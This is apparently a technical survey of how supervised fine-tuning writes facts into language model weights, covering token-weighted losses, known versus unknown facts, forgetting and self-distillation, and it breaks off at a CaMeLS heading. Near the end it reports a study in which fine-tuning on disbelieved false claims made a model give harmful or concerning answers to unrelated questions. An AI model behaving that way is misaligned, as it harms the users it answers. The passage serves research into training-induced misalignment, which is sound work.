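# Self-editing and knowledge updates in language models, and what they offer for handling doubtful facts in fine-tuning

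## What it means to update a model's facts selectively

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers first pretrain it on a very large body of writing, which stores a good deal of factual knowledge in its weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. They then usually train it further on a much smaller set of example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). SFT is mainly meant to teach the model how to answer, but the example answers also contain facts, and some of these are new to the model, wrong, or impossible for the trainer to check. Updating a model's facts selectively means controlling which of these facts end up in the weights.

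One body of research helps a model absorb new facts from a small amount of text, and another tries to keep doubtful statements out. Most researchers studying absorption have assumed that the new information is true, so it is an open question how much of their work applies to information that may not be.

Suppose a fine-tuning set contains the question "What happens if you crack your knuckles a lot?" together with this answer:

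> The popping sound comes from gas in the fluid around the joint. Over the years the habit can give you arthritis.

The gas sentence is well supported, but the arthritis sentence repeats a popular misconception. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of questions that some people get wrong because of a false belief, lists nearly the same claim among the false answers of OpenAI's GPT-3. Ordinary SFT raises the probability of "arthritis" after "can give you" by the same rule that raises the probability of "gas" after "comes from", and that rule doesn't depend on the evidence for either claim.

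### How facts get into the weights

A model has no list of facts that a trainer could correct line by line. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information between positions in the text, and then a feed-forward step processes each position separately.

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) offers the best-known account of where the facts sit. Leaving out some constants, a feed-forward step computes

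$$FF(x) = f(xK^{\top})\,V$$

where $x$ is the incoming vector, $K$ and $V$ are weight matrices and $f$ is a simple non-linear function. Each row of $K$ works as a key that responds to certain inputs, and the matching row of $V$ is the value that the step adds to its output when the key responds. On this account, a question about the location of Paris activates keys whose values make "France" more probable. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, develop a rival account, mostly for a one-layer model. There the vector for a subject already holds all of its attributes, added together, and the feed-forward step only picks out the one that the question asks for.

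Neither account implies that each fact has its own set of weights. SFT uses gradient descent, which computes the direction to change each weight to make the target text more probable, then takes a small step in that direction. A step that makes the arthritis sentence more probable can therefore change the model's answers to other questions.

*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) summarises earlier research according to which SFT changes the confidence of a model's responses rather than the places where it stores facts. Even if that is right, doubtful facts remain a concern, because unearned confidence is a large part of the problem. It is also hard to separate how a model answers from what it claims. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Stick to What You Know* that a factual example teaches the model how to answer and also requires it to produce particular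 claims.

### The loss, with a weight on each token

Write $x$ for the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the example answer. At each position $t$ the model reads the prompt and the earlier answer tokens $y_{<t}$, and gives a probability to every possible next token. SFT minimises the token-level cross-entropy loss:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

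Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. A target token that the model already gives probability 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the sum, while one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6.

Putting a coefficient $w_t \ge 0$ on each term gives the weighted form:

$$L_{w} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

With every $w_t = 1$ this is ordinary SFT. A weight of 0 takes the token out of the loss, and a rule that assigns such zeros is a loss mask. Values in between weaken the lesson without cancelling it. (Some versions divide by something other than $T$. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) divides by the number of tokens with non-zero weight, so each remaining token counts for a little more.)

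Chat models are usually trained with a mask already. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) describes how the trainer gives weight 1 to the assistant's tokens and 0 to the user's, because the model should learn to answer questions and not to ask them. Masking the arthritis sentence would apply the same method to part of the answer.

There is a good argument for leaving all the other weights at 1. *VCORE* (2025) explains that equal weights give an unbiased estimate of the gradient over the whole distribution from which the examples come. The argument is weaker when that distribution includes hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), because equal weights train the model to reproduce those too.

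The gradient shows more exactly what a weight does. Before computing probabilities the model gives each candidate token a score, called a logit. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, write the direction in which one token's loss pushes these scores as

$$w_t\,(e_{y_t} - \pi_t)$$

where $\pi_t$ is the model's full list of next-token probabilities and $e_{y_t}$ is a list with 1 at the target token and 0 elsewhere. The target's score goes up in proportion to $w_t(1-p_t)$, with $p_t$ the target's current probability, and every other token's score goes down in proportion to its own probability. At equal weights, a target with probability 0.01 gets a push of 0.99 and a target with probability 0.9 gets a push of 0.1. So SFT corrects hardest where the model least expects the target, whatever the reason for the surprise.

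The weight in the same expression is non-negative, so it can shrink or enlarge the push but can't reverse it. If the model already links knuckle-cracking with arthritis, masking the sentence leaves that link roughly unchanged, though training on the other tokens still moves the shared weights. The masked words also stay in $y_{<t}$, the text that the model reads. If the answer continued with "so you should try to stop", the model would still learn that advice as a natural continuation of the arthritis claim.

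### Unknown facts and unreliable facts

A "doubtful" fact can be one that the model does not know or one that may not be true. An unknown fact is one that the model does not produce when asked before fine-tuning, whether or not it is true. An unreliable fact is a statement whose truth is in question, whether or not the model already consistently produces it when asked. A fact unknown to one model may well be known to a larger one, but its reliability depends on the evidence, which is the same for every model. Becker and colleagues keep the two kinds of doubt apart by defining one set for the knowledge in a base model's weights and another for real-world knowledge, with neither set containing the other.

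In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) classify true facts by how often a model answers questions about them correctly. They put each question to Google's PaLM 2-S model with ten different prompts, and for each prompt they collect the model's top answer and sixteen random samples. If none of these is right, they class the fact as unknown. When asked who founded Science of Mind, the model answered Ernest Holmes every time. When asked where Benedict is, its answers included Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but never the reference answer, Hubbard County. The model gets other facts right only sometimes, so any sharp line between known and unknown depends partly on the choice of threshold.

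With the arthritis claim, and an invented slip by a careless annotator, the four combinations are:

| | The model already produces it | The model does not produce it |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | Ernest Holmes founded Science of Mind. | Benedict is in Hubbard County. |
| **False** | Cracking your knuckles a lot can give you arthritis. | Benedict is in Portugal. |

Training on the Holmes fact does little, since the model already knows it. Absorption methods are meant to teach facts like the Hubbard County one, although Gekhman and colleagues link ordinary SFT on such facts to more hallucination. Training on the Portugal claim would teach the model a new error, and training on the arthritis claim would reinforce an error it already has.

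Selection is hard because the loss doesn't match the rows of this table. The model may find both "Hubbard County" and "Portugal" very improbable, in which case both produce a high loss and a large update. Li and colleagues write that SFT "conflates informative novelty with unreliable supervision". The arthritis claim has a low loss, so nothing about it looks wrong. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives a working definition for such cases, which it calls self-consistent errors. The answer must be wrong, and fifteen random samples must all mean the same thing as the model's top answer. By definition, these errors will pass any check that treats agreement between samples as a sign of truth.

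The model's own probabilities are therefore good evidence of what is unknown but poor evidence of what is false. Many weighting rules rely on these probabilities, and *PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys several. One sets $w_t$ equal to the target's probability, and another masks every token whose probability falls below a threshold. These rules aim to avoid distorting what the model learned in pretraining, which is reasonable, though Wang and colleagues concede that in a specialised domain the important tokens may be the improbable ones. But a threshold used to filter out false claims would tend to mask Hubbard County along with Portugal and let the arthritis claim through.

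Using the table also requires knowing which row a statement belongs in, and the trainer rarely knows this. The trainer has a source of some quality, and perhaps a fact-checker's verdict or two documents that disagree. Some unreliable facts will turn out to be true, so a method that keeps all of them out will also exclude true facts.

### Where a trainer can intervene

A trainer who wants the model to learn the gas sentence but not the arthritis sentence can do any of four things: change the data, adjust the loss for each token, limit which parameters can change, or decide whether to accept the finished update.

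Changing the data is the most direct intervention. The trainer can delete the arthritis sentence, rewrite the answer around it, or leave it in, labelled as doubtful. Becker and colleagues rewrite each answer by splitting it into single claims, questioning the base model about each one, and having another model write the answer again without the claims the base model could not recall. This removes facts the base model doesn't know, but unreliable facts can remain because, as they note, a model's knowledge may include false beliefs. The trainer can also add newly generated text to the data. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) let the model write that text itself and call the result a self-edit.

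Adjusting the loss changes only the weights $w_t$ and leaves the text intact. It can target a single word, such as "arthritis", but a person or program has to find the doubtful tokens.

Choosing which parameters to train gives less precise control. A trainer can freeze most layers and train the rest, or freeze the whole original model and train a small addition to it. The standard way to do the latter is low-rank adaptation, introduced in *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021). It keeps a weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and learns a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices, so the layer computes $W_0x + BAx$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank (the inner dimension of the product) of 8, the trainer adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. Subtracting $BA$ later restores the original weights, so an update is easy to undo. Limiting the parameters restricts where the model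 can change, but the gradients from the gas sentence and the arthritis sentence still flow into the same $B$ and $A$, so it doesn't by itself choose between two sentences in one answer.

Finally, the trainer can let the update run and then decide what to do with it. A gate is a test that decides whether, or how strongly, something takes effect, and it can act on a training signal or on a finished update. Li and colleagues stress that a token weight shapes an update while the model is learning it, whereas a gate on the finished update scales a change that is already fixed. If $\Delta W$ is that change, the layer computes $W_0x + \lambda\,\Delta W x$. Setting $\lambda = 0$ discards the update and $\lambda = 1$ accepts it whole, while a negative $\lambda$ reverses it, which no mask can do. The weakness of this approach is that an update learned from a thousand answers contains both good and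 bad facts, and one decision applies to all of them.

To judge a finished update one has to ask what it damaged. Forgetting is the loss of knowledge that the model had before an update, caused by the update. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) treats the hallucinations that follow fine-tuning as a case of it, in which the model stops producing facts that it used to get right. A more general measure of change is the KL divergence, which tells how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

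$$KL(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_a \pi_0(a)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi(a)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as $\pi$ takes probability away from outcomes $a$ that $\pi_0$ favoured. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, use it to measure the distance between a fine-tuned model and its base model on the new task, and some training losses include it as a penalty to keep the model close to the base model. The divergence does not distinguish improvements from damage. Correcting a model's arthritis belief requires changing its distribution on questions about knuckles, and the penalty discourages that change as much as it would a harmful one.

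### Two methods named SEAL

Zweiger and colleagues, at MIT, call their self-edit method SEAL, for Self-Adapting LLMs. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models*, use the same name for an unrelated training objective, which adds a rejection token so that the model can decline to learn a target that does not fit its knowledge. Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, use "SEAL" for the method with the rejection token. Both methods bear on doubtful facts, so from here on SEAL means only the MIT method, and the other is called by its descriptive name, selective abstention learning.

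## Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

How much effort should go into keeping doubtful facts out of a model's weights depends on how learning them affects the model. Researchers have studied this mainly for unknown facts, starting from a conjecture by John Schulman and others that an example answer containing a fact the model can't recall teaches it both the fact and to answer confidently whether or not it has an answer. Gekhman and colleagues tested this by varying the share of unknown facts in a fine-tuning set while holding other things fixed.

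### Four degrees of knowing

The researchers first had to find out what the model PaLM 2-S already knew, using the ten prompts per question and repeated sampling described in the previous section. The questions came from EntityQuestions, a dataset built from the Wikidata database. Each question asks about one relation, which is a type of fact such as a birthplace or a founder. Each prompt began with four example questions and their answers, all about the same relation as the question being tested.

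Write $P_0$ for the share of correct answers among the model's top answers (those it gives when it always picks the most probable next token) and $P_+$ for the share among the random samples. The scheme, called SLiCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), then sorts facts as follows:

| Category | Condition | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | $P_0 = 1$ | 24% | Ernest Holmes founded Science of Mind. |
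| Maybe known | $0 < P_0 < 1$ | 23% | The capital of Toledo District is Punta Gorda. |
| Weakly known | $P_0 = 0$, $P_+ > 0$ | 17% | Scott McGrew is a journalist. |
| Unknown | $P_0 = P_+ = 0$ | 36% | Benedict is in Hubbard County. |

The procedure requires a lot of computation, with 170 answers per question and more than 15 million in all. It also marks an answer wrong unless it matches the reference exactly. When Gekhman and colleagues examined 100 answers that failed to match, 90 really were wrong, and most of the others were paraphrases. A different check supports the unknown category, since models fine-tuned on other questions still got at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions right. Later researchers have reused the scheme, sometimes in a simpler form. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025), for example, drops the weakly known category.

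### New facts are slow to learn and costly once learned

The training sets in the main experiment each had 6,142 questions from twelve relations and differed only in their proportion of unknown facts. Gekhman and colleagues updated all of the model's weights for 50 epochs (passes through the data), and by the end the model answered every training question correctly.

The test questions shared no subjects or answers with the training questions, so a model could not learn a test answer from the training data. If one fine-tuned model scores lower than another on this test, it is failing on facts that the original model could recall. Gekhman and colleagues call these failures hallucinations, a narrower use of the word than usual.

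The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Test accuracy peaked after five to ten epochs, when the model had fitted most of the known examples and few of the unknown. As it went on to learn the unknown ones, test accuracy fell. A linear regression describes the pattern:

$$\text{Accuracy} = \beta_0 + \beta_{kn}\,\frac{N_{kn}}{|D|} + \beta_{unk}\,\frac{N_{unk}}{|D|}$$

$N_{kn}$ and $N_{unk}$ are the numbers of known and unknown training examples that the model has fitted so far, and $|D|$ is the size of the training set. The estimates were $\beta_0 = 36.9$, $\beta_{kn} = 7.3$ and $\beta_{unk} = -8.3$, with an $R^2$ of 0.86. For a training set that is half known and half unknown, the predicted accuracy is about 40.6% if the model fits all the known examples and none of the unknown ones. If it fits the unknown half as well, the predicted accuracy is 36.4%, slightly below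 the intercept.

The regression pools measurements from successive epochs of the same runs, so some of the harm it attributes to unknown facts might come from long training in general. A filtering experiment is evidence against this. When Gekhman and colleagues removed the unknown examples from each training set and trained on the rest, 50 epochs did very little damage. With the unknown examples included, the damage at 50 epochs grew with their share. At the early peak, including them made almost no difference because the model had hardly begun to learn them.

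A trainer can therefore avoid most of this harm by stopping early or by removing unfamiliar examples, which a later section covers. Neither remedy depends on whether an example is true. Early stopping keeps out whatever the model learns slowly, which would include the Hubbard County example. The model should fit the arthritis claim early, because it already assigns that claim a high probability.

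Accuracy also fell on seven relations that were absent from the training set, by up to 6 points, compared with up to 14 on relations in the training set. Learning new answers to "Where is X located?" made the model worse at "Who founded Y?". Gekhman and colleagues took this as support for the conjecture that the model was learning to give answers it had no basis for, though later experiments make that interpretation less certain.

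#### The best-known facts are not the best training data

If unknown facts do harm, a natural plan is to train only on facts the model knows perfectly. Gekhman and colleagues compared training sets of equal size drawn from a single category, along with one that kept the natural mixture. The figures are percentages of test questions answered correctly:

| Training facts | All questions, best epoch | All questions, after 50 epochs | Highly known questions, after 50 epochs |
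|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 97.5 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 55.8 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 | 41.8 | 95.5 |

Training on maybe-known facts gave the best results. At the best epoch, the model trained on them answered 69.9% of the maybe-known test questions correctly, compared with 60.1% for the model trained on highly known facts, and it did almost as well on the questions that were easy for both. Training on some maybe-known facts apparently helps a model recall others, so a filter that kept only highly known facts would discard some of the most useful examples. After 50 epochs of training on unknown facts, the model answered 44% of the highly known questions incorrectly.

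Gekhman and colleagues also tried keeping the unknown questions and replacing their answers with "I don't know". When half the training questions were known and half unknown, accuracy with the original answers fell from 43.0% at the best epoch to 38.8% after 50 epochs. With the replacements, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions at the best epoch and 55.6% after 50. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 61.8% at both points, so the decline with longer training had disappeared. This accuracy isn't directly comparable with the earlier figures, because a model that may decline to answer can skip the hard questions.

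### Wrong answers copy the unfamiliar training answers

It isn't obvious why relabelling some training questions should change what a model does with different questions. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, give an explanation. On a familiar example, the model can lower its loss by using what it learned in pretraining to connect the question with the answer. On an unfamiliar one it has no such connection, but it can still lower the loss by learning what answers to unfamiliar questions tend to look like. Kang and colleagues call the result a "blind guess". It is the one distribution over answers, $G$, that gives the lowest total loss on the unfamiliar examples:

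$$G = \arg\min_{Q} \sum_{i \in U} \mathcal{L}(Q, s_i)$$

Here $U$ is the set of unfamiliar training examples, $s_i$ is the target for example $i$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss. The candidate distributions $Q$ don't depend on the question, so $G$ is the single distribution with the lowest training loss over all of $U$. Under SFT, $G$ equals the frequencies of the target answers in $U$. The hypothesis is that the model falls back on $G$ whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

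Researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 7B on two versions of a training set from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. In the first, the correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second, the familiar questions kept that spread, but the answers to the unfamiliar ones were half B and half C. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the test questions became less familiar, the model trained on the first set moved towards equal odds on all four letters, while the model trained on the second moved towards equal odds on B and C.

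A second test used TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions. When Kang and colleagues labelled the unfamiliar training questions "I don't know", the model gave that reply more often as test questions became less familiar. As a control, they put the same number of "I don't know" labels on randomly chosen questions. The model's use of the reply then did not depend on familiarity, so which questions are labelled matters more than how many.

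The same thing happens in reinforcement learning, where the model receives a numerical reward for each answer it tries. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. On a four-option question that the model can't answer, a random guess earns −1.75 on average. The models guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also earned −3, and abstained when it earned 0.

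For longer texts, trainers often use a reward model, a separate network that predicts the reward, but its predictions are also guesses when the material is unfamiliar. Kang and colleagues trained one on data in which unfamiliar examples mostly had low scores, so that it would tend to underrate claims it could not assess. Training with this reward model raised the share of true facts in generated biographies to 64%, compared with 53% for an ordinary reward model. In plot summaries, the share was 80%, compared with 54%.

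Becker and colleagues found related evidence in ordinary instruction data. They held the prompts and the number of refusals in a training set constant and varied only how many of the remaining factual claims the base model could recall. Fact-checking supported 51.8% of the claims in the model's biographies after training on known claims only, 39.5% after training on an equal mix of known and unknown claims, and 39.1% after training on unknown claims only. Most of the harm had therefore appeared by the halfway point, whereas Gekhman and colleagues' regression showed a steady decline. The model trained on known claims also refused to write 214 of 500 biographies, compared with 13 for the model trained on the mix, and produced far fewer supported claims in total. Kang and colleagues' hypothesis would predict something like this, because without the unknown claims, the model mainly had refusals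 to copy on unfamiliar prompts.

This is a reason for trainers to be cautious about simply deleting doubtful facts. Deletion stops the model from copying confident answers to questions it can't answer, but puts nothing in their place. A label such as "I don't know" gives the model a better blind guess. However, the hypothesis describes wholly unfamiliar questions, and Kang and colleagues say that the large middle ground of partly familiar ones needs a more detailed account. The hypothesis also doesn't cover the arthritis claim, where the model isn't guessing.

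### Learning new facts without losing old ones

Kang and colleagues explain what a model says when it has no answer, but not why it loses answers it had. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues treat this loss as a problem of continual learning, the study of how to train a model on new material without erasing the old.

In their main experiment, Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, an open model from Alibaba. They trained it on 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, and held out another set of highly known facts to test its memory. Accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93% once the model had learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. Accuracy on maybe-known facts fell more, from about 64% to 43%. When the unknown facts were left out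 of training, accuracy on the held-out facts stayed near 96%.

#### Freezing part of the network

If a trainer wants the format and not the facts, one option is to freeze the parts of the network that store facts. Kaplan and colleagues compared training the attention steps alone with training the feed-forward steps alone:

| What training changes | Unknown facts learned | Known training facts correct | Held-out known facts correct |
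|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Attention only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| All weights, no unknown facts in the data | n/a | 99.9% | 95.8% |

When only the attention steps were trained, the model learned the task but almost none of the new facts, and it forgot very little. This fits the view that feed-forward steps store facts, although Kaplan and colleagues think forgetting depends less on which part is trained than on how much new material the model absorbs. For instance, training only one part of the feed-forward step taught the model 24% of the unknown facts and left held-out accuracy at 88%.

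This result is appealing for handling doubtful facts because the method doesn't require a list of them. But it blocks the Hubbard County fact as firmly as the Portugal one. It was also less robust in larger models. With 7 or 8 billion parameters, training all of the attention weights no longer prevented forgetting, and Kaplan and colleagues had to train only one of the matrices inside the attention step.

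#### Self-distillation

Often the trainer does want the new facts. For this case Kaplan and colleagues use self-distillation, which penalises the model for moving away from an earlier copy of itself. They train for one epoch on known facts only, so that the model learns the format. They freeze a copy of this model, $\theta_i$, as the "teacher". Then they continue training on the full mixture with the loss

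$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{distill}}(\theta;\theta_i)$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary next-token loss and

$$L_{\text{distill}}(\theta;\theta_i) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim B}\left[\frac{\tau^2}{|M(y)|}\sum_{j\in M(y)} KL\Big(\text{softmax}(z_{\theta_i,j}/\tau)\,\Big\|\,\text{softmax}(z_{\theta,j}/\tau)\Big)\right]$$

Here $B$ is the training batch, $M(y)$ is the set of token positions that aren't padding, and $z_{\theta_i,j}$ and $z_{\theta,j}$ are the logits at position $j$ of the teacher and of the model in training. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. A temperature $\tau$ below 1 sharpens the distributions. The main experiments used $\lambda = 1$ and $\tau = 0.5$.

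Held-out accuracy ended at 90.8%, about 2 points below its peak, and the model still learned 93.4% of the unknown facts. It did so even though the penalty applies to the sentences that contain those facts, where the teacher favours other answers. At these settings, if a new fact depends on one token, the training loss and the penalty balance when the new answer has a probability of at least one half, so it ranks first. The other candidates share the remaining probability in the teacher's order, so the model can learn "Hubbard County" without changing how it ranks the other answers.

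That ranking seems to be what protects the old facts. Kaplan and colleagues got nearly the same benefit when they applied the penalty only to the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position, and no benefit when they applied it to 76 random tokens.

Methods that restrain the weights directly did much less well:

| Method, at its best setting | Unknown facts learned | Held-out known facts correct |
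|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Weight decay (shrinks all weights) | 90.9% | 80.4% |
| Penalty on distance from an earlier copy's weights | 94.9% | 80.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation (protects the weights that matter most to old knowledge) | 94.8% | 82.6% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

The comparison is a little unfair to elastic weight consolidation, which normally estimates the important weights from the old training data. Kaplan and colleagues had to use a sample of known facts instead. With a stronger penalty, the method held accuracy at 86.9%, but the model learned only 44.4% of the new facts. The LoRA result matters in practice because many trainers choose LoRA partly in the hope that it will disturb the original model less, and the reduction was small.

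#### The test on Alpaca

Short questions about capitals and countries are far from typical fine-tuning data, so Kaplan and colleagues repeated the comparison on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset in which facts appear only incidentally. They measured response quality with AlpacaEval, which uses another language model to judge responses against reference answers.

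| | AlpacaEval preference rate | Held-out facts correct at the end | Change from the highest value in any run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 38.8% | 82.0% | n/a |
| Standard SFT | 50.5% | 79.5% | −7.4 points |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% | −1.7 points |
| Attention only | 47.2% | 86.0% | −0.9 points |

The order of the methods is the same as before, but the effect is smaller than it looks in the last column. Standard SFT ended only 2.6 points below the base model, a difference of about six facts on a test of 229. It also reached the highest value, 86.9%, after its third epoch. Stopping there would have kept more facts than either remedy did, which agrees with Gekhman and colleagues' finding on early stopping. The AlpacaEval gap between standard SFT and self-distillation is also close to the run-to-run variation of 1 to 2 points.

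Self-distillation makes learning safer for old knowledge without making it selective. The loss would admit Portugal as readily as Hubbard County.

### Why new facts damage old ones

Kaplan and colleagues consider three possible causes of the forgetting. The behavioural explanation is essentially Schulman's conjecture that SFT rewards answering every question, so the model learns to do that and relies less on what it knows. If so, unknown facts should cause about the same amount of forgetting whatever they are about. The capacity explanation is that the network can store only a limited amount, so new facts replace old ones. Forgetting should then increase with the number of new facts and be spread widely. The interference explanation is that new facts disturb old ones that the network represents in similar ways. In that case, forgetting should be concentrated among similar entities.

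To separate these, they invented places and taught the model which country each was in. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question wording, countries and training procedure were the same for both. The number of places ranged from a thousand to a million.

The model learned all the invented facts in every condition. Accuracy on held-out real places fell by 39 points with a million realistic invented place names, but by no more than 4 with a million random identifiers instead. A shortage of capacity should have affected both. At ten thousand facts, accuracy fell by 10.3 points with the realistic names intact, 7.2 with one piece of each name replaced by random characters, 3.8 with two pieces replaced, and 2.1 with full random identifiers. The losses were larger when the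 model's internal representations of the invented names, measured before fine-tuning, were more similar to those of real cities. Replacing the country names with invented ones made almost no difference.

A simple model of memory shows why similarity would matter. Let $k_x$ be the network's internal vector for subject $x$, and $u_y$ the output vector for answer $y$. Treat the stored facts as a single matrix that pairs each subject with its answer $f^*(x)$:

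$$W = \sum_x u_{f^*(x)}\,k_x^\top, \qquad s_y(x) = u_y^\top W k_x$$

The network answers with whichever $y$ has the highest score $s_y(x)$. One training step on a new fact, with subject $x_j$ and answer $a_j$, adds $\eta\,(u_{a_j} - \bar u_j)\,k_{x_j}^\top$ to $W$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar u_j$ is the average output vector under the model's current prediction. The resulting change in the score of answer $y$ for an old subject $x_h$ is

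$$\delta_y(x_h) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_{a_j} - \bar u_j\rangle \cdot \langle k_{x_j},\, k_{x_h}\rangle$$

The final factor is the overlap between the two subjects. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of Greece for Milan, in proportion to the similarity between the vectors for Bergadena and Milan. A random identifier causes an equally large update, but it has little effect on Milan because their vectors overlap little. These effects accumulate over many new facts, and the model places Milan in Greece once they exceed the margin by which Italy was ahead. This would also explain why maybe-known facts are damaged most, if their margins are thinner. A limit on the size of the weight change ignores overlap, whereas a penalty on output probabilities acts on the scores directly.

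The experiment is strong evidence against the capacity explanation but is less decisive against the behavioural one. A model might learn to guess only when a question contains a certain kind of name, in which case training on strings like "Loc_fcfb46ee" would not affect its answers about Milan. Kaplan and colleagues also measure the loss of well-known facts, whereas Kang and colleagues measure answers to questions the model could never answer, so interference and blind guessing could both occur, on different questions.

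Other researchers link the damage to changes in attention. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university and field of study. They taught a small Qwen model the details of 2,000 of them in advance so that they could control what it knew. Fine-tuning on unknown facts reduced the model's attention to the person's name in a question, and accuracy fell along with it. Adding a penalty that held the attention outputs steady reduced the damage on the most affected questions, which suggests that the attention shift is part of the cause.

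Two of their results are useful to a trainer. First, a small number of unknown facts did much more harm when every training example of that type (every university, say) was unknown than when some were known. Second, adding known facts at the end of training, as 20% of the data, brought accuracy on the invented people close to that of a model trained on known facts alone. Mixing the same examples in throughout worked less well.

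Dang and colleagues also found that the harm spreads through similar wording more than through similar meaning. Questions that shared most of their words with the training questions lost 17 to 19 points, even when they asked for something different, while differently worded questions lost 6 to 7. This is hard to reconcile with the random identifiers, which did little harm even though they appeared in exactly the same question as the real places. Perhaps both the wording and the name have to be similar. Their experiments can't settle this, because the people they invented all had ordinary-looking names.

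*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) does not settle whether new individuals disrupt attention while leaving the stored facts largely intact, or corrupt the stored facts themselves. In its experiments, performance on old individuals collapsed within the first few hundred steps, when the model had learned very little about the new ones, whereas in the experiments of Gekhman and Kaplan the losses came later, as the model learned the new facts. Mixing old material back into the training data partly repaired the damage, as one would expect if some of the knowledge was still there.

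### Novelty and falsehood are different harms

Apart from the invented places and people, the new facts in these experiments were true. Gekhman and colleagues chose true facts deliberately, because if they had given a real person a false birthplace, the model might already have known the true one. They would then have measured the effect of contradicting a belief rather than adding a fact. Their results therefore show the harm from training on new facts, not from training on false ones, and remedies for one may not work for the other.

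Fine-tuning on true statements can produce a less truthful model than fine-tuning on less accurate text, if the true statements are unfamiliar to the model. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compares fine-tuning on reference texts, mostly from Wikipedia, with fine-tuning on a model's own writing after removing claims that a classifier marked as false based on the model's internal activations. For biographies by Mistral 7B, an open French model, the reference texts led to 54.9% correct claims and the filtered self-written texts to 76.6%, although the self-written texts contained more errors. The filter relied partly on outside fact-checking, because the researchers had trained the classifier on a small set of fact-checked claims. Still, a filter that checked each self-written claim against the reference text did slightly worse, at 69.5%.

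Familiar falsehoods can still be harmful. These scores are averages over many claims, and a filter based on the model's own beliefs would presumably keep a false sentence linking knuckle-cracking with arthritis if the model already believed it.

Fine-tuning a model on false statements it disbelieves can also make it misaligned, meaning that it gives harmful or otherwise concerning answers to unrelated questions. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on wrong answers to mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports questions, sorted into five levels of wrongness. The answers were not harmful in themselves, but the fine-tuned models became misaligned, and more so when the original model had disbelieved the answers more strongly. With the mathematics data, the rate of harmful or concerning answers rose from 4% at the mildest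 level to over 60% at the most extreme, with little loss of general ability.

They then trained the model on one false claim at a time, about twelve recent events whose true outcome it firmly believed. After training, it always asserted the false version. They used a classifier on its activations to estimate how strongly it still represented the true version as more credible. The more strongly it did, the more misaligned the model was (a correlation of 0.96). When the training data described a coherent world in which the false claim was true, the model came to believe the claim more fully and was less misaligned in eleven of the twelve cases.

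On this evidence, a doubtful statement is most dangerous when it contradicts something the model firmly believes. The Portugal claim contradicts no firm belief about Benedict, and the arthritis claim agrees with one, so neither should cause much misalignment, though both leave the model with an error. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues point out that a model cannot distinguish a true correction from a falsehood if the correction conflicts with its prior knowledge. Their evidence comes from false facts, but if the point holds, training a model to say that knuckle-cracking does not cause arthritis could carry the same risk unless the model also comes to believe it.

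## CaMeLS: learning which words to learn from

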